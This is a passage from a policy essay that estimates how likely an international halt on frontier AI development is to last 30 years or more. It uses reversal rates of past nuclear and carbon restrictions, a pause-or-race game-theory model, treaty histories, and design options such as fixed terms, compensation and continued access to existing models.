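chance of survival = (1 − h)^T

For the halt to have an even chance of lasting 30 years, h, the yearly risk that it fails, must stay below 2.3%, or 8.8% over each four-year American presidential term. If the halt fails when either the United States or China leaves, and their decisions are independent, each country's yearly risk of leaving must stay below 1.15%.

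| Length of halt | Highest yearly risk | Risk over each four-year term | Yearly risk in each of two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.4% | 12.9% | 1.72% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 8.8% | 1.15% |
| 40 years | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.86% |
| 70 years | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.49% |

The two countries' decisions would probably not be independent. If the same events tended to lead both to quit at once, each could have an annual risk of quitting between 1.15% and 2.3%, because their risks would partly overlap. The limit for each country would be lower if more countries could each end the halt alone. With five, it would be about 0.46% a year.

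American elections help illustrate these numbers. The presidency changed parties in five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024. If that rate continued, and the halt could end only when a new party took the White House, incoming parties would have to keep their opponents' policy about 88% of the time. They would routinely keep a restriction that both parties accepted, but rarely one they had campaigned against. Policy can also change quickly without such elections, as it did when China's leaders abandoned zero-COVID within weeks.

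A 30-year halt would have to be somewhat more durable than the restrictions compared in the last section. Leaving out the pandemic, 14 of them ran for about 224 years in total before a first reversal, an expiry or the end of 2026. Governments reversed eight, a rate of about 3.6% per year in force. At that rate, a restriction in a single country has a 34% chance of lasting 30 years. If a halt depends on restrictions in two countries, and their chances are independent, the chance that both last is 11%.

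Nuclear restrictions, which are more like an AI halt, were reversed at a rate of 2.9% a year, compared with 4.5% for charges on carbon and driving. At 2.9%, one country has a 41% chance of keeping its restriction for 30 years. But there were only eight reversals, so the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 7%, and that range doesn't account for the cases being famous or for some having influenced others. The figures are useful mainly as a check on the assumption that a treaty will stay in force.

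People who favor a halt because they think advanced AI could kill everyone would presumably want better than an even chance that it lasts. For a halt to have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, the yearly risk of it ending must stay below 0.35%, roughly a tenth of the rate in those cases.

### Risks that rise or fall over time

The assumption of a constant risk is convenient but probably wrong. Policy feedback theory predicts that repeal is most likely in the early years, before a restriction has gained defenders. Growing foreign competition, or better ways to train AI secretly, would make collapse more likely later. Compare two halts with the same yearly risks in opposite order:

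| | Risk falls | Risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 6% for 5 years, 2% for 10, 1% for 15 | 1% for 15 years, 2% for 10, 6% for 5 |
| Chance of lasting 15 years | 60% | 86% |
| Chance of lasting 30 years | 52% | 52% |
| Chance of lasting 40 years, if the final risk continues | 47% | 28% |

Both halts are equally likely to last 30 years. After 15 years, the halt with rising risk would look much more successful, but it would be less likely to last until emulation if emulation arrived late. Its supporters could easily mistake a quiet first decade for proof that it was secure.

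The case histories don't show which pattern to expect. Four of the eight reversals came within ten years and four came later, and the yearly reversal rate was about 3.5% in both periods. Austria's ban and Sweden's carbon tax are the only two cases that have run for more than 22 years without a reversal. They may be past the years when reversal was most likely, or they may have been less prone to reversal from the start.

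One crisis can use up much of the allowable risk. Suppose a recession or a war creates a 30% chance that the halt collapses in a single year. The risk in the other 29 years must then average about 1.15% a year, half the original limit, for the halt to have an even chance of lasting all 30 years.

### Costs that become more visible

At first, most people would lose little that they already had. They could keep using their chatbots and coding tools, and could only guess at what better ones would have done. The early visible cost would be financial. Barnett notes that companies are building data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving. If a halt made those investments lose value, many people with pensions or savings in shares would notice within days and know the cause.

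Barnett also expects restraint to become politically harder as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life. His argument is about governments that wait too long to act, so it applies only partly to a halt already in force. Growing dependence on legal models makes it harder to restrict those models later if they turn out to be dangerous or if someone finds a way to make them more capable, but it doesn't make people resent a ban on better ones.

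Existing models would become outdated as laws, medicines and programming languages changed, even though software does not wear out like Switzerland's reactors and factories could keep supplying monitored data centers with chips. Companies would have to update the models within the limits on training, and regulators would have to decide whether an update counted as an improvement. If the rules blocked useful updates, a service people relied on would get worse, and the moratorium would begin to feel like a phase-out.

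People would see the benefits they had given up much sooner if a foreign rival kept developing AI, particularly if it won a battle with a better weapon. According to Scher and colleagues, an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before another country reached the frontier.

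Fading fear would matter between governments too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model two countries that each choose to pause or race, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In this model, both countries can prefer a pause out of self-interest if they consider losing control of AI bad enough. If they fear it less and are nearly equal, both race.

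A simplified version, with invented odds of winning, shows the mechanism. Suppose two equal countries are pausing, each with a 50% chance of eventually getting safe superintelligence first, and that racing alone would raise a country's chance to 90%. If winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C, racing pays when:

0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15 × C > 0.5

This is true when C is below about 1.8. If the country's leaders come to believe the risk is only 5%, racing is worthwhile unless C is above about 7. The halt can therefore become unstable if leaders start to think a catastrophe is less likely, even if nobody has changed their view of how bad one would be.

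The paper, which hasn't been peer reviewed, presents evidence that fear of uncontrolled AI has been rising, which makes it more plausible that governments could agree to a halt. Over several decades, however, a successful halt would bring countries closer to equality by holding them to the same limit, and might leave them with no catastrophe to fear. In the model, both changes make racing more likely.

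### A payoff few people would notice

The promise of brain emulation would be a poor way to win public support for a halt. A working emulation of a fruit fly's brain might arrive within a decade, which would excite neuroscientists but not change most people's daily lives. In none of the polls described earlier were respondents asked whether they would want a halt to end with emulation, and some people might find emulated humans more disturbing than advanced AI.

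Research toward brain emulation could still produce benefits that people value along the way. The Allen Institute says digital brains could help scientists study Alzheimer's disease and addiction, and test drugs more quickly. A new treatment would win more public support than a complete emulation of an insect brain. But governments can fund brain research without restricting AI, so a treatment would build support for the research directly and for the halt only indirectly.

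If advanced AI is as dangerous as MIRI believes, each year of the halt also protects people from it, even if the halt ends before emulation works. After a collapse in year 15, companies with large stocks of chips might catch up quickly, but people would still have had 15 years of protection. This protection is a stronger argument for keeping a halt than emulation is, but it is harder to defend politically because nobody can see it, as with the lives a lockdown saved.

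### Fixed terms and conditions for leaving

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, any government could also leave with four months' notice.

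This is a sensible design for getting reluctant governments to sign, but it fits emulation badly, because seven years might only be enough to emulate a fruit fly. A halt with five-year terms would need five renewals to last 30 years. For even a 50% chance of lasting that long, each renewal would need at least an 87% chance of success, assuming nothing went wrong in between. If two governments had to agree independently, each would need a 93% chance of agreeing at every renewal. As with the Swiss moratorium, supporters would have to win again at each expiry, while opponents could wait for the halt to lapse. Finke also warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will spend its last years preparing for a race.

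A renewable five-year halt would let governments correct a mistake, and voters might accept it more readily than a thirty-year one. But it would be dishonest to present the halt as a five-year measure while planning to renew it until emulation works, and voters who noticed would have good reason to distrust the next promise.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a halt mainly by whether they track the real danger, then by how much freedom they leave governments and how easily everyone can verify them. He doesn't assess emulation, but his standards can be applied to it. As Soares argues, emulation would be easier to verify than "alignment is solved". Zanichelli and colleagues offer a minimum definition, which includes nearly all of a brain's neurons and an accurate map of their connections. But a brain running on a computer would not make other AI systems safe, so emulation does badly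 at tracking the real danger, Finke's most important standard, unless emulated researchers then solve alignment.

Finke based the four-month notice period on the fastest recorded construction of a frontier data center, so that countries could respond to a new rival before falling behind. But such short notice would also let a newly elected president leave the agreement before opponents had a chance to win back Congress. Finke says he wouldn't recommend such a clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, which is another reason wide membership matters.

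### Milestones, compensation and access to existing AI

Interim milestones could reassure people that the endpoint was getting closer. Sweden's nuclear phase-out had none, and its politicians dropped the deadline. During a halt, governments could commit to yearly research budgets and publish target dates for emulating the brains of a zebrafish and a mouse. But a missed date would support people's doubts that emulation was getting closer. Governments can promise budgets more safely than discoveries because they control their own spending.

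The carbon cases suggest that services, such as Washington's buses and ferries, work better as compensation than cash. A government might tax the use of existing AI and spend the money on medical research or retraining, under a law that would end those programs if the halt ended. This might not persuade people, because a legislature could fund the programs another way, but Washington's legislature could have done that too.

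Paying the people whose work the halt stopped would be affordable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Employing 20,000 of them at an assumed $500,000 a year each would cost $10 billion annually. Some could move into emulation or AI safety, where their jobs would depend on the halt. This would give the halt organized defenders, which most carbon prices lacked, but people whose jobs depend on a halt also have a reason to keep finding it necessary.

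Letting people keep using existing AI is probably the most valuable remedy, because it prevents losses instead of compensating for them. Barnett recommends it for the same reason. It would be especially useful in the first years, when people who had feared disruption could see that little had changed.

Access would also leave the chips in place, making the halt easier to break. If governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, as Germany would need years to restore nuclear power. Scher and his co-authors considered this objection but chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using safe AI. Their choice gives up some protection against repeal to make the halt less of a burden, and the carbon cases suggest that this is better at first. If support fell late in the halt, its defenders might regret that choice.

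### Why a halt might last anyway

Treaties often continue after the public stops thinking about them. Finke reviews several treaties that limited dangerous technology, some of which have lasted half a century.

| Treaty and year of signing | What happened |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
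| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Still in force; Russia admitted past violations |
| New START, 2010 | Expired in 2026 after one extension and a Russian suspension |

This is a serious objection to judging a halt by polls, and it is consistent with Downs's finding that institutions usually outlive the alarm that created them. But voters gave up almost nothing under these treaties, since most people have no personal use for nuclear warheads. An AI halt would deny companies and customers something they wanted to buy.

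The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is perhaps the closest match, since it limited future technology and ran for 30 years. The United States left without a public revolt, because its president had come to see other threats as more important. The Biological Weapons Convention survived even though the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. An AI halt that stayed in force while a secret AI project continued would have failed at its purpose.

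Supporters can also point out that an industry loses its lobby once it stops operating. German power companies, for example, don't want to return to nuclear power even when politicians invite them to, and the owners of Austria's only nuclear plant eventually stopped maintaining it. If AI companies similarly lost the staff and investors who want larger models, pressure to repeal the halt might weaken each year.

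But under the agreement that Scher and his colleagues propose, AI companies would stay in business by selling access to existing models, and they would have the money to lobby for permission to build better ones. Barnett adds that they could use AI to persuade the public. A halt that lets people keep using AI can't easily cut off the revenue of the companies that provide it.

Those companies might come to like the halt, because if nobody could train a larger model, the owners of the best legal ones would be protected from new competitors. Stockholm's center-right parties came to defend a congestion charge once they could spend its revenue, and a company with a protected market would have at least as good a reason to defend a halt. The halt's strongest opponents could then become its defenders, but a few firms would profit from a public restriction.

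A frightening incident could also renew support for a halt, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did for nuclear bans, and existing AI could still cause such incidents during a halt. But Chernobyl and Fukushima were 25 years apart, and Swiss support for a nuclear moratorium fell by about one percentage point a year between the country's two votes on it. At that rate, support would fall from two-thirds to about 42% if AI incidents were also 25 years apart.

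The response to an incident would also depend on its source. If a legal model caused a disaster, people might demand stricter rules. If a secret project caused it, they would have proof that other countries were cheating, and some governments would conclude that they had to race too. Scher and his colleagues recognize this problem, saying that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of leaving the agreement. Germany and Italy could turn away from nuclear power after Fukushima without checking what their neighbors were doing, but governments in an AI halt would have to check before they could safely respond in the same way.
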